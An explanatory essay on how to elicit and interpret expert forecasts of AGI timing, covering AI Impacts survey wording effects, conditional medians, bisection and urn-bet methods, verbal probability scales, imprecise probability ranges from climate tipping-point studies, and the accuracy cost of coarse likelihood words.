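The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December but published them only in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the places AI Impacts drew its list from.

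The newest dates were already 21 months old when they were published, and the earlier ones are now only of historical interest. The gap has narrowed, but 56 years is still large for two questions about roughly the same thing. Portfolio doesn't give separate results for fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so its article doesn't show whether that difference has also persisted.

The plain medians are even further apart. In 2016, people who gave probabilities for 20 years ahead gave a median of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a thousandfold difference. In 2023 the medians were 30% and 2%. Grace points out that full automation should instead come first, because the jobs people do are presumably a subset of all tasks.

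The questions about particular jobs that came before the one on full automation may explain some of this. The last of them asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just said that one occupation will take 90 years can hardly say that all of them will be automated in 30. People answering about HLMI had no such prompt and may never have pictured the hardest task. If that is what happened, the later date comes from people who had thought about the hard cases, although they may also have based their whole answer on a single job. The 2024 survey's researchers don't claim to know the cause.

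Adamczewski would treat the HLMI and full automation questions as two wordings of one question and pool the answers. With that change, and with medians in place of averages, the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worries that readers will otherwise choose whichever date they like, and he has some evidence. Of 20 works that cited the 2023 survey, seven quoted either date. All seven gave the HLMI date, and only one also gave the date for full automation.

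That is a good argument against quoting 2047 alone, but a weaker one for quoting 2073 alone, since giving both dates takes only one more sentence. A reader who sees only the pooled date can't tell that the answers behind it conflict.

### A date with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel on AI, asked a more careful version of the question in April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question in two parts. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happens.

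AGI here means an AI system on sale that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, and their median year is 2047.

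A newspaper could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", or into a 50% chance of AGI by then. Neither is right, because 2050 is a conditional median. It divides in half only the cases in which the panel agrees before 2100, and leaves out the 20% in which it doesn't. To remove the condition, multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(by 2050, if before 2100) × P(before 2100) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

Here is the same calculation for a single expert who gave all of the median answers.

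| By | If it happens before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her unconditional 50% date is when the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. That percentage is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is around 2057 if the curve is fairly straight there. For the panel, this is only an approximation, because the expert who gave the median answer to the first part of the question may not have given the median answer to the second.

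The condition matters most for sceptics. An expert who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving this century can still answer "2050" to the second part, meaning that if AGI does arrive this century, it is as likely to come by 2050 as after. Her unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 5%. Anybody who collects only the conditional years will group her with people who are nearly certain that AGI will arrive.

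Letting the panel decide settles in advance who will judge, which would have helped Huang and Fridman. But it makes 2050 a date for the panel's agreement, and AGI by the same definition could come earlier. The panel might take several years to agree about a system that already meets the definition, or might never agree.

Averaging 2050 with the 2042 from the AI Impacts survey would also be a mistake. HLMI also covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people, so it is in most respects the harder event, but its date is earlier. The difference in questions could help explain this, since AI Impacts asked what would be feasible, while the Institute asked about a product on sale and a vote. It could also matter that the two groups surveyed different people.

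### What unstable numbers are worth

The Institute also found that members of the public gave far lower probabilities of human extinction when they answered in odds ("1 in X") than in percentages. One plausible reason is that 1% looks like the smallest sensible answer in percentages, whereas "1 in 1,000,000" is as easy to write as "1 in 100". The respondents weren't experts and the question was about extinction, so the result doesn't show that AI researchers would change their dates in the same way. It is still a good reason to be careful with any format when the true probability may be very small.

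A sceptic could argue that if researchers put HLMI 17 years away under one wording and 34 under another, they may have no settled belief to report, and the questionnaire may be creating one. Adamczewski allows that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here instead of saying that the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, also notes that experts can't have a track record on predicting AGI itself.

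We know that the wording of the question changed the answers only because the answers were numbers. If AI Impacts had put its two wordings to the two halves of the sample and let everyone reply in words, both halves might have said "not for a while". The wording might have shifted people's beliefs just as far, but nobody could have measured it. An expert who refuses to give a percentage because percentages are sensitive to wording, and then says "probably not in my lifetime", is still giving an answer that wording can affect.

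This reply counters the argument for preferring words, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. A 17-year difference between two sets of answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and both could be badly wrong. So the sceptic is right that nobody should plan around a particular year from one of these surveys. But calling the answers worthless goes too far, because some uses need much less precision than an exact year.

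One such use is tracking changes in opinion. Between 2016 and 2023 the median fixed-probability answer for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20. Over the same period the median fixed-year answer for HLMI within 40 years rose from 30% to 50%. Researchers expected HLMI sooner whichever way AI Impacts asked. The later of the two dates from 2023 was 34 years away, still nearer than the 37 years that both halves together had given in 2022. But dates for different milestones can move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 28 years later, so someone who had seen only one of these changes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

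Forecasts can also inform decisions that depend on a threshold. Suppose that in 2023 a ministry would have prepared for machines that can do all human work if the chance of their arriving within ten years was at least 10%. On HLMI, which was about tasks, the median fixed-year answer for ten years was 10%, and the median fixed-probability answer was that the chance would reach 10% in five years. The ministry would have prepared on either answer, though only just on the first. On full automation, which was about occupations, the median for ten years was 0%, and the fixed-probability group didn't expect the chance to reach 10% for 40 years, so the ministry would not have prepared. Whether the question was about tasks or occupations affected this decision much more than whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability.

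With a single expert, a forecaster can go further than a survey and ask for both a date and a probability. If the expert says "20 years" for a 50% chance and later gives 30% for the next 20 years, the forecaster can ask which answer she would rather change. Some experts will see a slip and correct it. Others will defend both answers and want to keep them, and the forecaster should then record their probability of HLMI within 20 years as somewhere between 30% and 50%.

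## Reaching a number through comparisons and ranges

An expert who won't say "20%" can often say which of two things is likelier, or which of two bets she would rather have. A forecaster can use those choices to work out a date or a pair of probabilities. This suits people who find figures unnatural or too precise. It is less likely to persuade somebody who thinks a one-off event has no probability, because she will realise that her answers are being turned into one. Renooij's *Probability elicitation for belief networks* reviews several such methods, including one in which the expert compares the event with a spinning pointer landing on the red part of a wheel. Some experts realise that they are still being asked for a number, the share of the wheel that is red, so the forecaster may as well explain at the start how she will use the answers.

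### Splitting the future in half

Bisection gets dates from an expert by asking her to cut a period into two equally likely parts. Dstl describes it for any uncertain quantity. For a date, an interviewer could follow these steps:

1. Agree on the event, and ask for the earliest date the expert takes seriously.
2. Name a year and ask whether the event is likelier to come before it or after it, counting "never" as after. Move the year until she finds the two equally likely. This is her 50% date.
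3. Ask her to split the period before that date in the same way. This gives her 25% date.
4. Ask her to split the period after it, still counting "never" as late. This gives her 75% date.
5. Ask whether the four periods now look equally likely, and whether she would as soon bet on the middle two together as on the outer two. If not, let her move the dates.

The invented expert who held 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2070 can answer without mentioning a percentage. If she spreads her probability evenly between those dates, she would answer 2045, then about 2036, then about 2066.

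The fourth step can fail. If an expert puts 30% on "never", she has only 20% left for the years after her 50% date, so she will prefer "later or never" whatever year the interviewer tries. The interviewer should then record that she doesn't reach 75% at any date.

For the quarters, Dstl suggests asking the expert whether she would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side of the line. But for the 50% point it tells the interviewer to ask for the "most likely" value. This is harmless when the curve is symmetrical but misleading for most dates. For example, the invented survey respondent's fitted curve for HLMI reached 50% after 20 years, but her most likely year is only about nine years away, when the curve has reached just 22%. An interviewer who labelled that year "50%" would be out by more than a decade.

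Experts need some practice. In January 2011 Dstl tried bisection on four analysts, asking them to estimate the shortest road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford. They said they had struggled at first to understand the questions about quarters. A good warm-up would be to estimate a date the expert cares less about, such as when a journal will reply to her.

Dstl also describes a method with chips, which better allows for the possibility that the event never happens. The interviewer draws a row of boxes, and the expert distributes 10 to 20 chips among them according to how likely each is. For a date, the boxes could be five-year periods plus one for "later" and one for "never". With 20 chips, each stands for 5%. Chips are easy to move, which may help an expert who feels that stating a number commits her to it.

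### Betting against an urn

When the deadline is fixed and the forecaster needs only the likelihood, they can ask the expert to compare the event with a draw from an urn of 100 balls. The expert chooses between £100 if the ball is red and £100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and the forecaster varies the number of red balls.

| Red balls in 100 | Her choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | AGI by 2035 | Her probability is above 10% |
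| 30 | The urn | Her probability is below 30% |
| 20 | She can't choose | Nothing yet |

The forecaster should record 10% to 30%. The expert couldn't choose between the bets at 20 red balls, but that is different from finding them equally good. If she had found them equally good, one more red ball would make her prefer the urn. If she still can't choose at 21, or at 24, she doesn't have a probability of 20%. The forecaster can try 15 and 25 to narrow the range, and should stop once the expert can't choose at either.

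The order of the questions affects the range. Renooij describes anchoring, in which people start from a figure and adjust too little, so a forecaster who starts with 50 red balls may give a range that is too high. Starting with very few red balls, then very many, and working inwards should help.

It also helps to reverse the bets, so that the expert chooses between betting on a blue ball and betting on AGI *not* arriving by 2035. If her range is 10% to 30%, she should take the urn when it has 90 blue balls and bet against AGI when it has 70. The reversal matters most for an expert who avoids ambiguity, which the two-bet test detects. She judges each bet by its worst case, so in the first round she switches to the urn as soon as it has more than 10 red balls, as if she put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 10%. In the second round she switches as soon as it has more than 70 blue balls, which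 implies a probability of 30%, so both rounds are needed to find her range.

Some interviewers offer a sure sum in place of the urn. In Renooij's example the gamble pays $10,000 if the event happens and $1 if not, and the interviewer looks for the sum x that the expert finds just as good:

x = 10,000 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

If an expert settles on $2,000, the formula gives a p of about 20%. But a cautious person who believes the probability is 20% might take $1,000 to avoid gambling, and the formula would then give 10%. With the urn, both options are gambles for the same prize, so caution has much less effect.

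### When the prize comes late or loses its value

Both bets should pay on the same day, because paying the urn bet today and the AGI bet in 2035 would distort the answer. Suppose the expert puts the probability at 20% and discounts money by 5% for each year she has to wait. £100 paid nine years from now, in 2035, is then worth about £63 to her today, so she will switch to the urn at 13 red balls rather than 20.

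A common payment date doesn't fix a second problem, which is that AGI might change what £100 is worth. It could make most goods nearly free, or kill the person who placed the bet. Let v be the value of £100 in a world with AGI, as a fraction of its value in a world without. The AGI bet is worth p × v to the expert. The urn bet pays in both worlds, so with a share r of red balls it is worth r × (p × v + 1 − p). She finds them equal when

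r = p × v ÷ (p × v + 1 − p)

For an expert who believes 20% and wants the highest average value, the switch comes here:

| Value of £100 if AGI arrives | Red balls at which she switches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A quarter as much | 6 |
| The same | 20 |
| Twice as much | 33 |

The bottom row is plausible. Someone who expects to lose her job to AGI might want the money more in that world, and would treat the bet as insurance. The top row is the worst case. An expert who thinks AGI would be fatal has no reason to bet on it, however probable she thinks it is, so her choices would make her look like a complete sceptic.

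Hypothetical bets avoid most of this. The forecaster can say, "Imagine there is a reliable record of the future in an envelope. Someone opens it tonight, and if you've won, you're paid tomorrow." The money then comes right away, before AGI has changed any prices. News that AGI was coming in 2030 might still change what the expert would do with £100, so a small prize that she would use up immediately, such as dinner, works better than cash. The drawback of a hypothetical bet is that the expert loses nothing by answering carelessly.

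Because the prize is imaginary, the forecaster can often drop it and ask whether drawing a red ball or AGI by 2035 is more likely. Renooij words the question about the wheel this way, and notes that the answer doesn't depend on the expert's attitude to risk. Dropping the prize also spares people from betting on disasters. Renooij mentions a doctor's distaste at winning a two-week holiday if a patient dies, and an AI researcher might feel the same about a bet on catastrophe.

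### Using one event to cap another

Some experts won't compare AGI with an urn but are sure about the order of events. That is enough for a bound. If B can't come before A, then every future in which B has happened by some date is one in which A has happened too. So for any date t,

P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t)

Full automation of labour includes surgery, so it can't come before machines can do a surgeon's whole job. A roboticist might think full automation too vague to forecast but know a lot about surgical robots. If she gives a 15% chance that machines can do the surgeon's whole job by 2040, her probability of full automation by then can be at most 15%. She can do the same for other difficult occupations, and the lowest probability she gives is the cap. If she also thinks some other job would probably remain unautomated in 2040 even if surgery had been automated by then, her 15% cap falls by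 more than half, to below 7.5%.

The surgeon example is safe because the order follows from the definitions. An expert's belief that machines will replace AI researchers before surgeons is only a forecast, and the forecaster should allow for its being wrong:

P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t) + P(B comes before A)

With 40% for AI researchers by 2040, and a 5% chance that surgeons go first, the cap on surgeons is 45%.

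Renooij describes a fuller version by Druzdzel and van der Gaag. The expert can say whatever she likes, in words or numbers, and the analyst turns each statement into an equation or inequality and computes the highest and lowest probabilities that satisfy them all. The method then picks the most likely point between those bounds. If the expert has refused to give a number, it would be better to stop at the bounds, because she never chose that point.

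A cap can only be as good as the forecast it comes from. If jobs are a subset of tasks, full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI, but the 2023 AI Impacts medians for 20 years ahead are 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. Lowering the 30% to 2% or raising the 2% to 30% would satisfy the inequality, which gives no basis for choosing between them. A single expert whose forecasts conflict can at least decide which one to revise.

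Removing the conflict won't necessarily make her more accurate. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report two of Wright's studies in which people whose probabilities obeyed the rules more closely were no better calibrated. In one of them, forecasts that the researchers calculated from simpler judgements did no better than direct ones. Wright, Bolger and Rowe compare consistency to a metre rule that is 99 cm long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time. For events in the far future, though, they think consistency is all an analyst can secure.

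### Words and numbers on one scale

Wright and colleagues also advise letting people answer in the form they prefer. Many experts prefer words, and a group at Utrecht University built a scale that accepts both words and numbers. The group needed hundreds of probabilities from two cancer specialists for a computer model of oesophageal tumours (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2001, *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network*). The doctors had little experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities, and the usual methods worked badly. A line marked 0, 50 and 100 gave them "very little to go by". Mathematical notation confused them. They couldn't picture 100 patients with the same rare combination of features, and they found bets involving tumours hard to imagine and sometimes unethical.

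Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, explain how they made the alternative, using a different group of people at each stage:

1. People listed the Dutch words they commonly used for probability. Seven came up most often.
2. Others put the seven in order, and mostly agreed.
3. Others judged how similar each pair of words was. The researchers turned these judgements into distances and got "certain" at 100%, "probable" at 85%, "expected" at 75%, "fifty-fifty" at 50%, "uncertain" at 25%, "improbable" at 15% and "impossible" at 0%.
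4. Others made decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug to a patient who might be allergic to it. It made no difference whether they read the probability as a word or as a number.

The finished scale is a vertical line with the numbers on one side and the words on the other. The words sit near the numbers but not level with them, partly so that nobody takes them for exact translations. The expert can mark any point on the line.

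This freedom was useful because oncologists hardly ever say "impossible" to a patient. The two doctors used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less and marked a point below the printed 15%. They thought more in words when they felt less sure. In the early interviews they tended to circle a word, but by the later ones they were writing numbers beside their marks, so using the scale may also help reluctant experts learn to use figures.

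The doctors gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour with the scale, after the researchers had tried other methods on and off for more than a year without success. Most of the work moved to the researchers, who spent about ten hours preparing for each two-hour interview and another two to five processing the answers. The doctors had also had a year's practice by then. Students on a medical decision-making course also found the scale faster than bets. But when other students tested it on expert chess players, who estimated their chances of winning from given positions, the players found it no faster or easier than numbers alone, words alone or an unmarked line.

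Accuracy is harder to judge. Van der Gaag and colleagues could check 368 of the model's probabilities against hospital records, and 68% fell within the margin of error. If the doctors had been right every time, about 95% should have. The model found the correct stage of cancer for 85% of 156 patients, up from 51% on the first attempt. The improvement came after the researchers corrected errors in the records, added three missing diagnostic tests to the model and entered some extra facts about the patients, so it is little evidence of how well the scale works.

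Witteman and Renooij ran a more controlled test on 107 arts and mathematics students. About half used the double scale and half used the same line with numbers only. They had five minutes for eight puzzles with known answers, such as the chance that two people in a class of twenty share a birthday. The correct answer to that puzzle is 41%, and the four groups' average answers ranged from 16% to 26%. The type of scale had no significant effect on accuracy. Students with the double scale found the puzzles easier and felt surer of their answers, but how sure they felt was unrelated to whether they were right. When another 21 students did the puzzles twice, two weeks apart, the overall correlation between their answers was 0.75, though for seven of them the two sets of answers weren't significantly related.

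The scale gets answers without making them noticeably worse, but it may make people overconfident. For a timing judgement, the forecaster can print it beside "AGI by the end of 2035" and use whatever words the expert prefers. She would need to add marks between 0% and 15%, because the scale has none there and many sceptics will want to answer in that range.

### Probability ranges for climate tipping points

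A forecaster can also ask for a range. The best-known example in climate science is *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009). A tipping point is a threshold at which a little more warming causes a disproportionate change. Kriegler and colleagues asked experts about five such changes: a reorganisation of the Atlantic currents, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a more persistent El Niño.

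Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in a questionnaire on a computer, each working alone. They picked the changes they knew about and rated their own expertise. Then they gave a lower and an upper probability that warming would trigger each change, for three paths of global temperature up to 2200. Kriegler and colleagues wanted experts to rule out only the probabilities that didn't fit their beliefs, whereas most elicitations look for the one that fits best.

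Forty-three experts gave ranges, but nine gave none, even though all had volunteered. Some of the 43 also declined to give ranges for particular changes, for example because the models were inconclusive or because the melting of Greenland was too far in the future. Kriegler and colleagues accept that the volunteers may have been more worried about tipping points than their peers, and that naming an event can make it seem more likely. A range gives some protection against these biases, since an expert can express concern with an upper figure of 30% and doubt with a lower one of zero, so the researchers concentrated on the lower figures.

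A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Some of that width came from the questions, because each temperature path was a broad band, and an expert might think a change unlikely at the bottom and likely at the top. A loose definition of AGI would widen experts' ranges in the same way.

To combine the ranges, Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower figures and the upper figures separately, using only experts' answers on the subject they rated themselves best at. With equal weights, for example, ranges of 10% to 30%, 20% to 90% and 0% to 60% combine to give 10% to 60%. They had no good way to tell whose judgement deserved more weight, and they doubted that equal weights fairly represented this uncertainty, so they also let the weights vary by 50% and by 100% and took the widest result.

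| Weight on each expert | Combined range |
|---|---|
| One third | 10% to 60% |
| Between one sixth and one half | 7% to 70% |
| Between zero and two thirds | 3% to 80% |

Kriegler and colleagues could draw conclusions even from ranges this wide. They called a probability "significant" if the lower end of its range was above 10% and "large" if it was above 50%. For warming of more than 4°C, most experts gave a significant probability to all five changes, and a large one to the loss of the Greenland ice and the Amazon forest. They calculated that the probability of triggering one or more of the five changes was at least 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C, and at least 56% for warming above 4°C.

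These figures are minimums, and they are easy to misquote. *The odds of tipping* (2009), the press release from Kriegler's own institute, PIK in Potsdam, stated that under 2 to 4°C of warming at least one part of the climate system would tip "with a one in six chance". A reader would take that as the scientists' best estimate, but they had said the chance was *at least* one in six.

Millner and colleagues have a different complaint, that the results are hard to interpret because the questionnaire asked everyone for a range without first checking whether a single probability would do. An expert with a definite 25% in mind might say "20% to 30%" because the form asks for two numbers. This is a good reason to ask first for a single number from anyone who might give one. The complaint is weaker for an expert who has already refused, since the alternative is to record nothing.

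Few people seem to have repeated the exercise. Lam and Majszak (2022) observe that papers on tipping points very often rely on one of a handful of elicitations, including Kriegler's. When Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reassessed the subject, they used published research to give a range of temperatures at which each system might tip, rather than asking experts for ranges of probability. Ecologists have come closer. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports interviews with 20 experts about threats to bays in New Zealand. Interviewers asked each expert for the lowest and highest plausible impact on a scale from 0 to 1, then a best estimate, then how confident they were that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. The sequence would work well for dates. An expert might say "2032 at the earliest, 2080 at the latest, probably about 2050",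 and then that she is 70% sure the date falls between the first two. But that last answer is a probability, so some experts will stop after the third.

### What a wide range rules out

A wide range can be useful, depending on the decision, unless it is as wide as 0% to 100%. Several of Kriegler's experts gave ranges close to that. Consider the ministry that should prepare for AGI by 2030 if the chance is above 10%. An adviser's range of 20% to 90% settles the decision, because all of it is above 10%. A range of 5% to 15% sounds better informed but leaves the decision open, because it includes values on both sides of 10%.

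People also tend to mistake a wide range for a low probability. PIK had to explain that uncertainty about tipping points doesn't mean they are improbable. An expert who says 10% to 30% for AGI by 2035 has ruled out 2% as firmly as 60%.

The objection is stronger when the ministry must decide how much to spend, not just whether to prepare. If being caught unprepared would cost £10 million, a range of 10% to 30% puts the average loss between £1 million and £3 million, so preventing it is worth at least £1 million and at most £3 million. The expert's answer doesn't settle whether to spend an amount between those limits, so the ministry has to decide how cautious to be.

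Experts may also give wide ranges so that nobody can prove them wrong. The forecaster can test for this by repeating the urn comparison. Someone who has given a range of 0% to 100% for AGI by 2035 should be unable to choose between AGI by that date and drawing a red ball from an urn where one ball in 100 is red. She should be equally unable to choose when 99 are red. Most people will have a preference in at least one case, and the forecaster can then start to narrow the range. An expert who can't choose in either case has no view on the date, and the forecaster shouldn't count her among the optimists or the sceptics.

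## Using words for likelihood and for time

An expert who won't choose between bets may still say that AGI is "unlikely" by 2035. Her answer is useful only if the listener knows what she means by the word. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story and is the largest test so far of how much vague language reduces the accuracy of forecasts.

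A forecaster who accepts words can guard against this by giving every expert the same list of words with published ranges, or by letting experts choose their own words and then finding out what each expert means by them.

### One list for everybody

American intelligence analysts work from a fixed list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. An analyst who states a likelihood has to use one of these terms:

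| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should use terms from only one column, and if they mix columns, they must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale has no term for 0% or 100%. Neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so 20% could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

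Analysts may also say how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, such as the quality of their sources, but they mustn't put this in the same sentence as the likelihood. A hurried reader could take "we have high confidence that AGI is unlikely by 2035" to mean that AGI by 2035 is nearly impossible. Confidence and likelihood are separate. Most people, for example, would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But analysts sometimes give only their confidence. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. It included a scale of likelihood terms, but its key judgements used none of them and relied on "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead.

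A fixed list works only if everybody uses the same one. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the American scale with the one used by British Defence Intelligence and found that the two differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20% to 45% on the American scale and 15% to 20% on the British one. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it meant anything below 33%. The American list has also drawn criticism in the United States, where an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, calls on analysts to rethink how they express probability.

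A forecaster can use Directive 203's list with an AI expert by agreeing with her on the event and the deadline, then asking which row fits best. The expert should see the percentages before she chooses, or the forecaster will be attributing to her a range she never accepted. If she objects to seeing them, a list of her own may suit her better.

### A list for each expert

Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, let people build their own vocabularies and then tested how well they judged with them. Two of the three describe the procedure more fully in a later review (Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*):

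1. Everybody had to use "certain", "toss-up" and "impossible".
2. Each person picked eight more phrases from a list of 64, so that the whole set covered the range from 0% to 100%.
3. Each person then rated how well different probabilities fitted each phrase.

The ratings for a phrase form a curve, which psychologists call a membership function. Suppose an expert rates how well "unlikely" fits four probabilities on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). She gives 0.4 to 10%, 1 to 20%, 0.8 to 30% and 0.2 to 40%, and nothing to any others. The forecaster can take the peak, which is 20%, or an average weighted by the ratings:

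(0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40) ÷ (0.4 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 56 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 23%

An expert who dislikes numbers can do the third step with pictures. In an earlier experiment, Wallsten, Budescu and others showed people pairs of spinners with different shares coloured in, and asked which spinner a phrase described better and by how much.

The 21 people in the 1993 study chose 60 different phrases between them. Only eight phrases appeared on more than five people's lists, and 20 appeared on just one. So a forecaster who gives everyone the same seven terms is asking most of them to use words they wouldn't have picked.

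Each person then judged 600 statements about geography, demography and history, using words in some sessions and numbers in others. Half of the statements were true, and the other half were false versions of them. People's probability scores were virtually identical either way, and this held under three payment schemes. People were also consistent in both forms. If a person's word for a statement stood for 70%, their word for its opposite tended to stand for about 30%.

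The main difference was that people were more overconfident when they used words than when they used numbers. Statements they called "very likely" turned out true less often than their own scaling of the phrase implied. They were also less inclined to say "toss-up" than to say 50%. Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people choose 50% when they are unsure because they can defend it whatever the outcome. The usual measure of overconfidence leaves out the middle category, so these people may look less overconfident than they are. If so, the difference in overconfidence between words and numbers is smaller than it seems.

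This is the best evidence that an expert who answers in words is not necessarily less accurate. But it comes from 21 people answering quiz questions, and the researchers had measured what each phrase meant to each person. When a scientist tells a journalist that AGI is "unlikely", nobody has measured what she means by the word.

Budescu and Wallsten also review experiments in which one person acts on another's judgement. People who bid for gambles after hearing the chances in words did as well on average as people who heard numbers, but their bids had 2.4 times the variance. Estimates based on words were as accurate as those based on numbers when an event had two possible outcomes, but less accurate when it had four, which matters for timing. With four outcomes, people tended to think that "even chance" fitted 25% best, apparently because they judged "even" against an equal split.

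"In which decade will AGI arrive?" has at least four possible answers. An expert who calls the 2040s "likely" may mean only that this decade is more likely than any other, which could be true at a probability of 35%. A question with only two outcomes, such as "Will AGI exist by the end of 2045?", is safer to answer in words.

### What coarsening costs

A verbal scale coarsens probabilities, meaning that it replaces exact values with a few broad categories. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

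The researchers scored the original forecasts, rounded each one to the middle of its category, and scored them again. On Directive 203's scale, for instance, a forecast of 22% becomes 32.5%, the middle of "unlikely". They also tried a scale with seven equal categories, one with three categories for low, moderate and high confidence, and one with two categories for phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The last four columns show how much worse the average Brier score became.

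| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Directive 203 | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, who were the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to two categories changes the 2% to 25% and the error to 0.0625, 156 times as big. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories.

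The researchers rightly conclude that vague language consistently sacrifices accuracy, but how much depends on the scale. For the whole group, Directive 203's seven terms made forecasts less than 1% worse, which a forecaster could reasonably accept to get an answer from somebody who would otherwise give none. "We judge that" made them nearly a third worse. In one case, rounding even helped. When the researchers put the whole group's most extreme forecasts into seven equal categories, the median score improved by 0.5%, probably because some of those people had been overconfident.

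The study doesn't test experts who speak only in words, because everyone in it gave a number, which the researchers rounded afterwards. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to answer in words or in percentages. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst has to decide where her judgement falls on the number line before she can choose the right term. That is plausible for an analyst with Directive 203's table in front of her. But an expert who refuses numbers may have nothing more exact in mind than "unlikely", in which case using the word loses no information.

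An expert may also think differently when she answers in words. The psychologist Alf Zimmer claimed that people pay more attention to qualitative evidence when they can reply in words and to quantitative evidence when they have to give a number. Budescu and Wallsten found this intriguing but thought it needed further study.

Friedman and colleagues also had a practical reason for rounding numbers. Nobody can score "high confidence" without knowing whether the speaker meant 70% or 90%. The personal scales that Wallsten and colleagues used avoid this problem but require an extra session with each expert.

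The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed. The losses persisted over longer and shorter periods within the data, but none of the data covers forecasts made decades ahead. A superforecaster who can usefully tell 3% from 8% for an election in the spring may not be able to do the same for AGI by 2050.

### What readers hear

Even if the expert and the forecaster agree on what a word means, readers of the forecast may understand it differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of communicating Directive 203's ranges to 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Everybody read the same eight sentences from American intelligence reports, with "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" appearing twice each. After each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability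 its writers had in mind.

The researchers compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges overlap by 10 percentage points and together span 19, which gives a score of 53%.

| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
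| By clicking a link to a table | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% |

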